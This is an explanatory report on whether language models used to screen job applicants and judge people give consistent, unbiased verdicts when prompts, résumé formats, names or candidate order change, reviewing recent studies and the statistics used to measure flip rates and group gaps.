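# Do Language Models Apply Stable Standards When Judging People Across Rephrasings?

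## What it means to judge people by a stable standard

A large language model is a program that produces text, a word or part of a word at a time, after training on a very large body of writing. Developers built these models for general use, and some organisations now use them to judge people, for instance to screen job applicants or to grade the calls that customer-service staff handle. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, repeat an estimate that roughly 90% of employers filter or rank candidates with AI tools of some kind. (How many of those tools are off-the-shelf language models is hard to say, since companies rarely disclose it.)

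A model that judges people can go wrong in two ways. It may give a different verdict on the same person when something irrelevant changes, such as the phrasing of the request or the order of the candidates. Or its verdicts may favour one group. A model can have either fault without the other, though people often call both "bias".

### How a language model judges a person

An organisation that wants a model to judge an application sends it a prompt, the text the model responds to. The prompt contains the application and instructions that describe the job, the criteria, and the form the answer should take. The model usually replies with a score, a yes or no, or a choice between candidates.

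*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had the model score one résumé at a time, given a list of the skills and tasks that the occupation requires, and then compared two candidates' scores. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had models answer yes-or-no questions about transcripts of real calls, such as whether the worker greeted the customer, and report their confidence from 0 to 100. Castleman and colleagues put two résumés in one prompt and let the model pick either candidate or decline to choose.

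The form of the answer affects what a test can detect. A score can drift by a few points without consequence unless the candidate is near a cut-off. A yes-or-no answer hides any drift that doesn't change the verdict. *Compared to What* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of answering yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85. A test that only counts changed verdicts will miss this shift.

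Chance can also affect a model's judgments. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. A human recruiter can remember yesterday's decision and try to match it, but a model has no record of earlier requests unless the operator puts it in the prompt.

### Which changes are irrelevant

A model judges by a stable standard if its verdict stays the same under every change that is irrelevant to the decision. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this kind of requirement as an invariance:

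$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $f$ gives the model's output, and $g$ is a change to the prompt, such as a new name at the top of the résumé.

Aristotle held that justice requires treating like cases alike, and lawyers have argued about the maxim ever since. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a paper on legal precedent, recounts the standard objection that the maxim is empty without a criterion for which similarities matter. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike*, partly disagree. They formalise the maxim and find that it has enough content to settle far more cases than most people would want. On either view, someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant before testing a language model.

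Castleman and colleagues define a stable standard by dividing the possible contents of a résumé into attributes that are relevant to a given job and attributes that are not. It follows that a candidate who has all of a rival's relevant attributes, plus at least one more relevant attribute, should rank higher. Candidates with identical relevant attributes should count as equal, whatever their other differences. They call this clean division an idealisation, and some attributes do not fit consistently into either group.

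Chen and Xiao treat polishing a résumé with AI as a pure change of presentation, since it adds no new skills. That seems right for a technician's job, but for a copywriter's job the prose is a sample of the work. Good prose used to be evidence about applicants for other jobs too, because it took effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on the hiring platform Freelancer.com and simulated a market in which AI has made the written application useless as a signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a platform that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between a closely tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. So a feature of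 an application can become less relevant within a few years.

Neighbourhood in a mortgage application is harder still. Location affects the value of the house, which secures the loan. But where housing has a history of segregation, location is also a proxy for race, and a lender who never looks at race can still turn down one group more often. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records. The bureau now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning harm that a neutral-looking practice does to one group whatever the lender intended. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Mortgages are a partial exception because disparate-impact claims against residential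 lenders survive under the separate Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. Two organisations sued over the rule that October, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). A lender who relies on postcodes may therefore face different federal rules for a car loan and for a mortgage.

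A test can show that a verdict depends on how polished the writing is or on a person's postcode, but not whether it should. Test designers should state in advance which changes they count as irrelevant. Sometimes a change is relevant, and the verdict should change with it. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) label each test prompt by whether race or gender matters to a correct response, and require matching responses only where it does not.

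### Four properties that come apart

Once the list of irrelevant changes exists, there are four things to measure.

**Random variation** is how much verdicts change when the request stays the same. To measure it, the tester sends each request twice and calculates the share of cases in which the verdict differs, called the *retest baseline*. This share can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), which tested models that grade text rather than people, about 14% of verdicts changed on a rerun at temperature 1. Many items never changed, but the rate for one item reached 56%.

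**Sensitivity to wording** is how much the verdicts change when the phrasing does and the meaning does not. The measure here is the *flip rate*, the share of matched cases in which the verdict changes although nothing relevant to it has changed. With $N$ cases, and $Y_i$ and $Y_i'$ for the two verdicts on case $i$,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[Y_i \neq Y_i']$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. (Mayilvaghanan and colleagues use the same formula, averaged over several versions of each case, and for scores they take the average absolute difference.) A flip is not necessarily a mistake. As Chen and Xiao note, it may correct a verdict that was wrong to begin with.

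A model **leans towards a group** if it gives that group favourable verdicts more often than another group when their applications are otherwise identical. The *group gap* is the difference between the two rates. It is usually measured with a *name-swap test*, which sends the same application under names associated with different groups. The flip rate counts every flip, but flips in opposite directions cancel out in the group gap.

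**Validity** is how often the model rates the better-qualified candidate higher. Measuring it requires pairs of candidates where the tester knows who is better. Such pairs are scarce in real life, so researchers construct them. Castleman and colleagues did this by adding one to three qualifications to a base résumé or removing them from it. When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the stronger candidate in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. When they differed by three, it did so in 99% of pairs.

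Some invented judges make it easier to see that these properties are independent.

| Invented judge | Same request sent twice | Reworded request | Group gap | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | Verdict never changes | Verdict never changes | None | None |
| Tosses a coin | Changes half the time | Changes half the time | None | Chance |
| Accepts any application with an even number of letters | Never changes | Changes about half the time | Close to none | Chance |
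| Scores on merit, then adds a bonus for group A | Never changes | Never changes | Large | High within each group |

A judge that rejects everyone is perfectly consistent and treats all groups alike, but it is useless. Pres and colleagues warn that training for consistency alone can lead to trivial solutions of this kind, and they recommend training for accuracy at the same time.

Real systems can also be consistent without being valid. As Castleman and colleagues write, "a model can be valid yet unfair, or consistent yet invalid". One of the screeners Chen and Xiao tested, a simple keyword matcher, changed only 4% of its comparisons when the presentation changed, partly because the rewritten résumés kept most of the key phrases. But it found the stronger candidate only 49% of the time, which is about chance. The most valid language model in the study found the stronger candidate 78% of the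 time but reversed 30% of its comparisons.

Confusing the properties leads to wrong conclusions, as Yang and colleagues show. They took 919 medical exam questions about patients and swapped the patient's gender, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the first result on its own is almost no evidence of gender bias, though it could easily be mistaken for it.

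### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known formal definition of fairness to an individual comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. In plain words, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. As a formula, in slightly shortened notation:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

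Here $a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute, such as race, and $a'$ is some other value. The variable $x$ is everything else on record about the person, and $U$ stands for unobserved background factors. $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction or verdict, with a subscript for the value that the attribute is set to. The left side is the probability of verdict $y$ for the person as they are, and the right side is the probability of the same verdict had their attribute been $a'$. The two must be equal for every verdict and every value of $a'$.

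Computing the right side requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what. We first infer the person's probable background factors from their record. We then set the attribute to $a'$, recompute everything it influences, and see what the verdict becomes.

Kusner and colleagues show why the third step matters with the example of an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to drive red cars, but are no more aggressive than other drivers. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race, even if it never looks at race. If one of these drivers had belonged to another race, the car might have been blue and the premium lower, so the pricing fails the definition. The simplest remedy in this example is to include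 race in the calculation. In a linear model, this removes the part of colour that reflects race and leaves only the part that reflects aggression.

A name-swap test is much narrower than Kusner and colleagues' definition. It changes only the name, whereas they would also let the school, neighbourhood and work history change wherever race has influenced them. A lender's model could pass every name-swap test and still fail their definition because it relies on postcodes, which race can influence. Research on language models mostly uses the narrower version. Demir and colleagues restate the condition for two prompts that differ only in demographic wording, and require approximately the same behaviour on both. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues state that they mean consistency under controlled changes, not a causal property.

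The full definition has drawn objections. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which counterfactual world to consider. For example, the formula doesn't determine whether an applicant would have grown up in the same street had she been of another race, so the causal model has to specify this. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the definition amounts to little more than equal rates of favourable predictions across groups, a far simpler condition. A reply disputes this in its title, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Kusner and colleagues themselves state another limitation, which is that the definition takes no account of how good the predictions are, so a judge who rejects everyone satisfies it.

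### A worked example

Suppose an employer sends each of 1,000 applications to a model twice, once under name A and once under name B.

| | Yes under name B | No under name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes under name A** | 300 | 60 |
| **No under name A** | 50 | 590 |

In 890 pairs, both names get the same verdict. The other 110 are *discordant pairs*, which are two versions of one application that differ in one irrelevant detail and receive different verdicts. The flip rate is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%. Name A gets a yes 360 times and name B 350 times, so the group gap is 1 percentage point.

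Could a gap of that size be luck? The standard tool for matched pairs is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs. If the model leans neither way, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a coin, and the question becomes whether 60 heads in 110 tosses is surprising. With $b$ and $c$ for the two counts, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|60-50|-1)^2}{60+50} = \frac{81}{110} \approx 0.74$$

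The result is far below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. With 110 discordant pairs, the split would have to be at least 66 to 44 to reach that threshold.

The 1 subtracted in the numerator is a "continuity correction", which makes the test more cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) advise against it in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* because they think it makes the test far too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the corrected test gave a false positive 1.9% of the time on average, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. The correction hardly matters here. Without it, the statistic is 100/110, or 0.91.

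The gap may not be zero even though the result is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of B to about 3 points in favour of A. The test also does not measure the flip rate. If the counts had been 255 and 245, the model would have reversed half of its verdicts, but the test statistic would have been even smaller, at 0.16.

Now suppose the employer also sends identical requests twice, and 4% of the verdicts change. This retest baseline doesn't affect the group gap or the result of McNemar's test, but it does change how to interpret the 11% of verdicts that flipped after the swap. Random variation alone would account for about 40 flips in 1,000, and the swap produced 110, so randomness doesn't explain all of them.

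The subtraction has an exact meaning. For a given application, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of a yes under each name. If the model's replies are independent of each other, the two versions get different verdicts with probability $p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$. Two identical requests get different verdicts with probability $2p_A(1-p_A)$ under name A and $2p_B(1-p_B)$ under name B. Take the average of those two away from the first expression, and what remains is

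$$(p_A - p_B)^2$$

So the flip rate minus the retest baseline is the average *squared* effect of the name, while the group gap is the average effect with its sign. Effects in opposite directions cancel in the group gap but still add to the flip rate. In the example, the name might decide the verdict for 70 applicants, 40 of whom do better as A and 30 as B, while chance causes another 40 flips, split evenly. That gives 60 flips in favour of A and 50 in favour of B. The model then has no detectable lean towards either group, even though the name decides whether 70 people get the job interview.

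Even then, what the name signifies may not be the cause, because swapping a name also changes the text, and some models react to almost any edit. The employer also needs a comparison like the one Yang and colleagues ran, which rewords something harmless of about the same length and leaves the name alone. If that also reverses 11% of the verdicts, the model is sensitive to wording in general. If it reverses only 4%, the flips come from the name.

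## Experiments that reword the instructions or the application

A tester can reword either the instructions or the application. Rewording the instructions imitates two recruiters who ask for the same thing in different words, while rewording the application imitates two people with the same record, one of whom writes better or had help. The published results seem to conflict. In some experiments models changed fewer than one in ten verdicts after a rewording, and in others they changed three or four in ten.

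### Medical and moral dilemmas

The best-controlled experiment comes from medicine. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put together 50 cases in which a doctor must choose between two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital or discharging them. In 24 of the cases, neither option won over more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians. The models were much more decided. The researchers asked 12 models about each case ten times at temperature 1, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases.

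They then tested three of the most capable models of the time, rewording the ethically relevant sentences in each case at five strengths, from a fifth of the words to all of them. The average flip rate stayed below 9% at every strength, compared with a retest baseline of 3%. Heavier rewording caused slightly more flips, but its strength explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

Models that ignored those sentences would also have a low flip rate, so Chandak and colleagues checked by reversing the sentences' ethical meaning. The flip rate rose to 23%, so the models do take the sentences into account. But the comparison also makes the 9% less reassuring. After subtracting the baseline, a complete reversal of meaning changed about 20% of verdicts, while paraphrase, which should have changed none, changed up to 6%.

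In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five frontier models on 100 moral scenarios, with and without a "thinking mode" in which the model reasons before it answers. The scenarios included ten pairs that differed only in wording, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Thinking mode did not improve consistency, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 matched on all ten pairs without it but on nine with it.

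Ten pairs is a very small sample. A model with a true flip rate of 30% would still have about a 15% chance of flipping on at most one of them. Pooling the five models and two modes gives 6 flips in 100 comparisons, which is more reassuring, but the pool reuses the same ten pairs, and they may be easy ones. The five models agreed with one another on 79 of the 100 scenarios when thinking was off. Some of the six flips may also be due to chance, since repeating a request word for word changed the verdict on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

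The models' explanations were less stable than their verdicts. Madur also had the models name the ethical theory behind each verdict, and on repeated calls the theory they named changed in 4 to 22 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. This matters to employers who keep a model's stated reasons as a record of why it rejected an applicant.

Neither experiment concerns hiring, and both reworded the case rather than the instructions. Chandak and colleagues did change the instructions once, by removing the requirement to choose. The models still chose in about 99% of responses, and they made the same choice on repeated trials as reliably as before. But a model could make the same choice every time under each set of instructions and still choose differently from one set to the other.

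### Hiring instructions and job adverts

The few experiments on reworded hiring instructions have had mixed results. Castleman and colleagues got similar results with each of three versions of their prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no detectable effect of rewording a hiring prompt. *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on hiring decisions in Dutch and found all four sensitive to how the prompts were written. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two others with 7 and 9 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026.

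The disagreement may come from the languages, the models or the choice of measure. Castleman and colleagues mainly report validity, an average over many pairs of candidates. Suppose that two prompts each lead a model to the stronger candidate in 80% of pairs. If the model errs on entirely different pairs under each prompt, its verdicts differ on 40% of all pairs, although the averages are identical. Similar averages guarantee a low flip rate only when validity is very high. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs on average, and at that level two prompts can disagree on at most 8% of pairs.

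An earlier approach was to spread the risk over several phrasings. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, wrote a series of template prompts that asked a model to email a named applicant about the outcome of their application. They then measured how the name affected the chance of an acceptance. Using many templates makes it less likely that a quirk of one phrasing drives the result, but averaging over them hides how much the verdicts differ between templates. (Adding details about the company is another kind of change, because it gives the model new information.)

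The format of a request can greatly affect how well a model screens résumés, even when the content stays the same. Developers train chat models on text with fixed markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Chen and Xiao sent requests to score résumés with and without these markers. Adding them raised the validity of Llama-3.1-8B from 62% to 78% and that of Gemma-2-2B from 29% to 58%. An organisation that runs such a model itself and leaves out the markers gets a much worse screener and no error message.

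A job advert is also part of the instructions, since it describes what the employer wants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the advert and kept the candidate fixed. Six open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's gender or race and stated that no other background was available.

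For gender, they wrote 20 adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and 20 with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women's average rating was 6.72 for the competitive adverts and 7.53 for the cooperative ones, while men's was 6.85 and 7.11. Only the women's change was statistically significant, but showing that women and men were treated differently would take a direct test of the women's change (0.82) against the men's (0.26). The two sets of adverts also describe different jobs, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator. Withholding the job titles left most of the effect in place, but a description can still make the kind of work obvious.

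For race, they wrote 20 pairs of adverts with the same job title. One advert in each pair used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
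| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

Non-White candidates started more than a point ahead of White candidates, and on average the "cultural fit" wording shrank that lead without reversing it. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the wording as a penalty for non-White candidates, whose ratings did fall further. Mistral was an exception to the average and rated non-White candidates 1.27 points lower under this wording. An auditor who compared Black and White candidates would find a difference of 1.29 points with one set of adverts and 0.09 with the other. A measurement of how far a model leans towards a group may therefore hold only for the wording the auditor used.

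I'm not sure this counts as an irrelevant change, though.

The models were recommending jobs to people, not screening applicants, and an advert that welcomes underrepresented candidates gives such a candidate a reason to apply. The blank profile also gave the models little information besides race, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that this probably made the effects larger.

### Résumés with the same facts in a different form

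Chen and Xiao ran the most direct test of whether presentation changes a hiring verdict. It had six steps:

1. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, a database of the skills and tasks that jobs involve, and drew up a list of requirements for each.
2. They invented six candidates per occupation (two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified), which made 102 profiles.
3. They produced each candidate's résumé in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and a version with the errors and misplaced lines that software can introduce when it extracts text from a file.
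4. A program rejected any version that lost a required fact, added an unsupported skill or gave away the candidate's level. Of 510 versions, 505 passed.
5. A model scored each résumé separately, and the candidate with the higher score won the comparison. Six candidates make 15 pairs, so there were 255 pairs across the 17 occupations.
6. They compared each pair's result in bullet-point form with its result in the other four forms, which gave 1,000 comparisons after exclusions.

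Because no model saw two résumés at once, the order of the candidates could not affect the result.

| Model | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |

These flip rates are high, but they overstate how often a model switches which candidate it rates higher. Chen and Xiao record each comparison as a win for one candidate, a win for the other, or a tie, and they count any change among the three as a flip. If two candidates both score 80 as bullet points and one scores 81 after polishing, that change counts as a flip, just as a full reversal does.

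They don't report how often ties occurred, but their validity figures count a tie as a failure to find the stronger candidate, so we can estimate a minimum. Without the chat markers, Gemma-2-2B had a validity of 28.7%, whereas a model that guessed and never gave ties would reach about 50%. Unless Gemma picked the weaker candidate more often than the stronger one, at least 43% of those pairs must have been ties. Ties may be rarer for the better models, but a flip rate that separated ties from reversals would be much more informative.

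Some pairs are also equal by design. In 51 of the 255 pairs, three per occupation, the candidates are at the same level and the correct result is a tie, so any small change in one score produces a flip. At most, if all of these pairs flipped every time, they would account for about 20 percentage points of each model's flip rate. The flip rate among the remaining pairs, where one candidate is stronger, would still be about 12% for Llama-3.1-8B and 27% for Mistral-7B.

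Chance is harder to rule out, because Chen and Xiao report neither a retest baseline nor the temperature. If they set the temperature to zero, the baseline was probably small. *Fragile preferences*, which tested the effect of option order, found that models choosing between résumés, including Llama 3 8B, were nearly deterministic at that setting. At temperature 1 the baseline could be substantial. It was about 14% for the text-grading models in *The Coin Flip Judge*, and when a comparison depends on two separate scores, either score can vary.

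However, chance cannot explain all of the flips. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and Xiao report that 25% of comparisons flipped with the wordier résumés, 38% with paragraphs, 40% with AI polish, and 47% with extraction errors. Chance alone would affect all four forms about equally, so whatever the baseline was, the 22-point gap between the wordier résumés and those with extraction errors must come mostly from the text.

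The program that checked the résumés could verify that required fields were present, but it may have missed some real changes. A skill might be harder to spot or less convincing in a scrambled document, for example. Castleman and colleagues inspected 80 pairs of model-written résumés by hand and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that changed only in the summary. Errors at that rate would not explain flip rates of 30% to 40%.

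The design probably understates the effect of presentation, because both candidates in a pair always had the same form of résumé. If polishing adds five points to everyone's score, it doesn't change which candidate in a pair scores higher. In a real applicant pool, some people polish their résumés and others don't, so those five points would decide close cases.

### Résumés that a model wrote

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested that kind of mismatch in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 real résumés from before AI writing tools were common and had each model write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. The model then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, in random order, and had to pick the stronger one.

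Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to the applicants'. Xu and colleagues then adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and grammar, and the larger models still preferred their own by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means that it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the applicant's 9% if the two were equally well written.

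The models may have preferred their own summaries because they were better written. The statistical adjustment accounts for this only to the extent that the measured features capture good writing, so Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to judge 30 pairs each. The three models tested in this comparison tended to pick their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the applicant's. In another check, the models polished the applicants' summaries instead of writing new ones. Most models still preferred their own versions, but the preference was weaker.

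Much of what is called "self-preference" seems to be a preference for machine-written prose in general. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for quality, Llama 3.3-70B showed little preference for its own summaries over those of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over the other models' by 12% to 16%, far less than it favoured them over human writing.

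The figure of 82% is also a poor measure of how much the prose helps a candidate. The model has to choose between two summaries of the same person, so even a very slight preference can decide nearly every pair. If the model scored each summary out of 100 instead, the same preference might amount to a single point. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists of four from pools of ten, and found that résumés with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. But each pool contained two versions of five candidates' résumés, so every human-written résumé competed against one with the same qualifications. The advantage should be smaller where candidates differ in merit. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, likewise found that self-promotional text that adds no qualifications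 can raise a résumé's rank, most reliably when the candidates are similar.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text cut Llama 3.3-70B's preference from 79% to 30%, but DeepSeek-V3's only from 72% to 60%. The other remedy, a majority vote between the main model and two small models with little preference of their own, reduced the preference to between 23% and 30% for all three main models. This reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have halved the preference by overruling the main model a quarter of the time. The coin tosses would also have halved the main model's advantage over chance at finding the better candidate, so a remedy of this kind should also be tested on how well it finds the better candidate.

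### Why the results differ

The experiments on medical and moral dilemmas reworded the case, just as Chen and Xiao reworded the résumé, but the dilemma experiments had far lower flip rates. The flip rate therefore doesn't really depend on whether the instructions or the application is reworded. The dilemma experiments also used much more capable models, a different task and a different way of recording the verdict.

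The models surely explain part of it. Castleman and colleagues found that larger and newer models have higher validity, which lowers the maximum flip rate wherever there is a right answer. A model with a validity of 96% can flip on at most 8% of pairs, but one with a validity of 78% can flip on up to 44%. Size made no clear difference among Chen and Xiao's six models. Llama-3.2-3B flipped least, and Mistral-7B, which is more than twice as large, flipped more than most. But none of the six had more than 8 billion parameters, so these results don't show what happens in larger models.

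Larger models are not more stable under every kind of rewording. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the preference for AI-written summaries grew with model size, from none in Llama 3.2-1B to 12% in Llama 3.2-3B, 28% in Mistral-7B and 79% in Llama 3.3-70B. A large model may react less erratically to wording in general but still favour one style of prose more consistently than a small model does.

The task matters because flips happen in close cases. Suppose that rewording moves each candidate's score up or down at random, independently of the other's, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the candidates start $d$ points apart, the probability that they change places is

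$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 5$, candidates who are 5 points apart change places 24% of the time, and candidates who are 20 points apart do so 0.2% of the time. The same model, with the same sensitivity to wording, can therefore look very unstable or almost perfectly stable depending on who is in the test.

What counts here is whether the case is close for the model, and people may see it differently. Chandak and colleagues' cases divided physicians, but the models nearly always gave the same answer, so a paraphrase had little chance of tipping them. A fifth of Chen and Xiao's pairs were exactly equal. More capable models have trouble with equal candidates too. Castleman and colleagues gave models two versions of one résumé, reworded and with different identity cues, and found that they did not reliably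 decline to choose. (Since the wording and the cues changed together, this result cannot separate their effects.)

How verdicts are recorded adds to this effect. A choice between two treatments hides small shifts in judgment, but comparing two numerical scores can turn those shifts into flips, especially if ties are common.

None of these experiments ran the same models on both tasks, so how much each explanation contributes is unknown. A fairly cheap experiment could answer much of this question by giving Chen and Xiao's 505 résumés to current frontier models, sending each résumé twice to obtain a retest baseline, and reporting ties separately from reversals. Running the six small models on Chandak and colleagues' 50 medical cases would complete the comparison.

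## Experiments that change the order of candidates or the form of the question

An employer can put the question to a model in different ways without changing a word of the instructions or résumés. The model might score each candidate alone, choose between two, or rank a list. If it compares candidates, one of them has to come first in the prompt. The employer also decides whether the model may rate two candidates as equal. These choices affect who wins and how strongly a model appears to favour one group, even though they have nothing to do with merit.

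### Choosing between two résumés

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on 70 professions. Language models wrote ten résumés and ten job descriptions for each profession. Each model under test read a job description with two résumés, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and had to choose the better-qualified candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. After discarding the 0.4% of replies that were invalid, he had 30,690 choices.

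Women won 56.9% of the comparisons, and the candidate listed first won 63.5%. All 22 models favoured women. All but one favoured the first candidate, and the exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second. Because the swap puts the woman first in one presentation and second in the other, the two averages are enough to work out how the effects combine:

| | Chance of winning when listed first | Chance of winning when listed second |
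|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70% | 43% |
| Man | 57% | 30% |

The order of the candidates mattered about twice as much as their names, and a man listed first was usually preferred to the woman listed below him.

Rozado reports averages but no flip rate, though we can work out a minimum rate from the averages. If the woman wins both before and after the swap, a different résumé has won each time. For women to win 13.8 points more often than men, this must have happened in at least 13.8% of pairs. Some of the other flips will be due to chance, because Rozado drew the temperature at random between 0 and 1, but without a retest baseline we can't tell how many.

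Several variations changed how candidates were identified:

- Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%.
- Adding pronouns to one candidate's name, such as "she/her" for a woman, gave that candidate 53.0% of the wins. This helped men as well as women, although the pronouns say nothing about qualifications.
- Replacing the names with "Candidate A" for the men and "Candidate B" for the women gave A 52.3% of the wins. The letters themselves may suggest an order.
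- Alternating the two letters between men and women brought the result to parity. Rozado calls this a sanity check, and parity was indeed the only reasonable outcome once the models had no sign of anyone's gender.

Finally, the models scored each résumé on its own, from 1 to 10. Women's average score was still higher, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant difference.

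### Why a forced choice magnifies a small preference

Suppose that a model forms an impression of how good each résumé is. Let $D$ be the woman's résumé minus the man's, before the names have any effect, and suppose that across many pairs $D$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The woman's name then adds a fixed push $\delta$. She wins whenever $D + \delta$ is above zero, which has probability

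$$P(\text{woman wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Women won 56.9% of the time, which implies a push of about $0.17\sigma$. The same calculation for the first-listed candidate's 63.5% gives about $0.35\sigma$. (Fitting both effects at once barely changes this, to 0.18 and 0.35.)

The mean of zero is a safe assumption because each résumé appears under both names. It's less safe to assume that the distribution is normal, that the push is the same for every pair and all 22 models, and that exact ties never occur. A model may not represent quality as a single number, so the push is best read as a summary of the model's choices.

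The result depends heavily on $\sigma$, which describes the candidates as much as the model. Suppose the push is worth one point on a 100-point scale. If the candidates are nearly identical and the gaps between pairs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the favoured candidate wins 84% of the time. This falls to 57% when the standard deviation is 6 points and 52% when it is 20. Rozado's résumés were close in quality because similar prompts had produced them. He argues that this resembles the last stage of hiring, when only a few similar finalists remain. It doesn't resemble the first screening of a varied pool of applicants.

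This arithmetic may not explain the whole difference between scores and choices. Using the 0.09 from the single scores, the formula predicts that women should win 52.5% to 53.6% of direct comparisons, depending on which standard deviation the 0.09 refers to, but they won 56.9%. Perhaps comparing two people makes the name matter more, or perhaps whole-number scores are too coarse to show a small preference. *The Coin Flip Judge* found a similar mismatch when models graded pairs of texts. The models still picked winners even though the average gap between two texts' scores was 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other.

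An obvious remedy is therefore to score candidates separately, which removes their order from the prompt. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also found that separate scores were more robust when models judged texts. Adding irrelevant features that the judging model was biased toward flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of separate scores.

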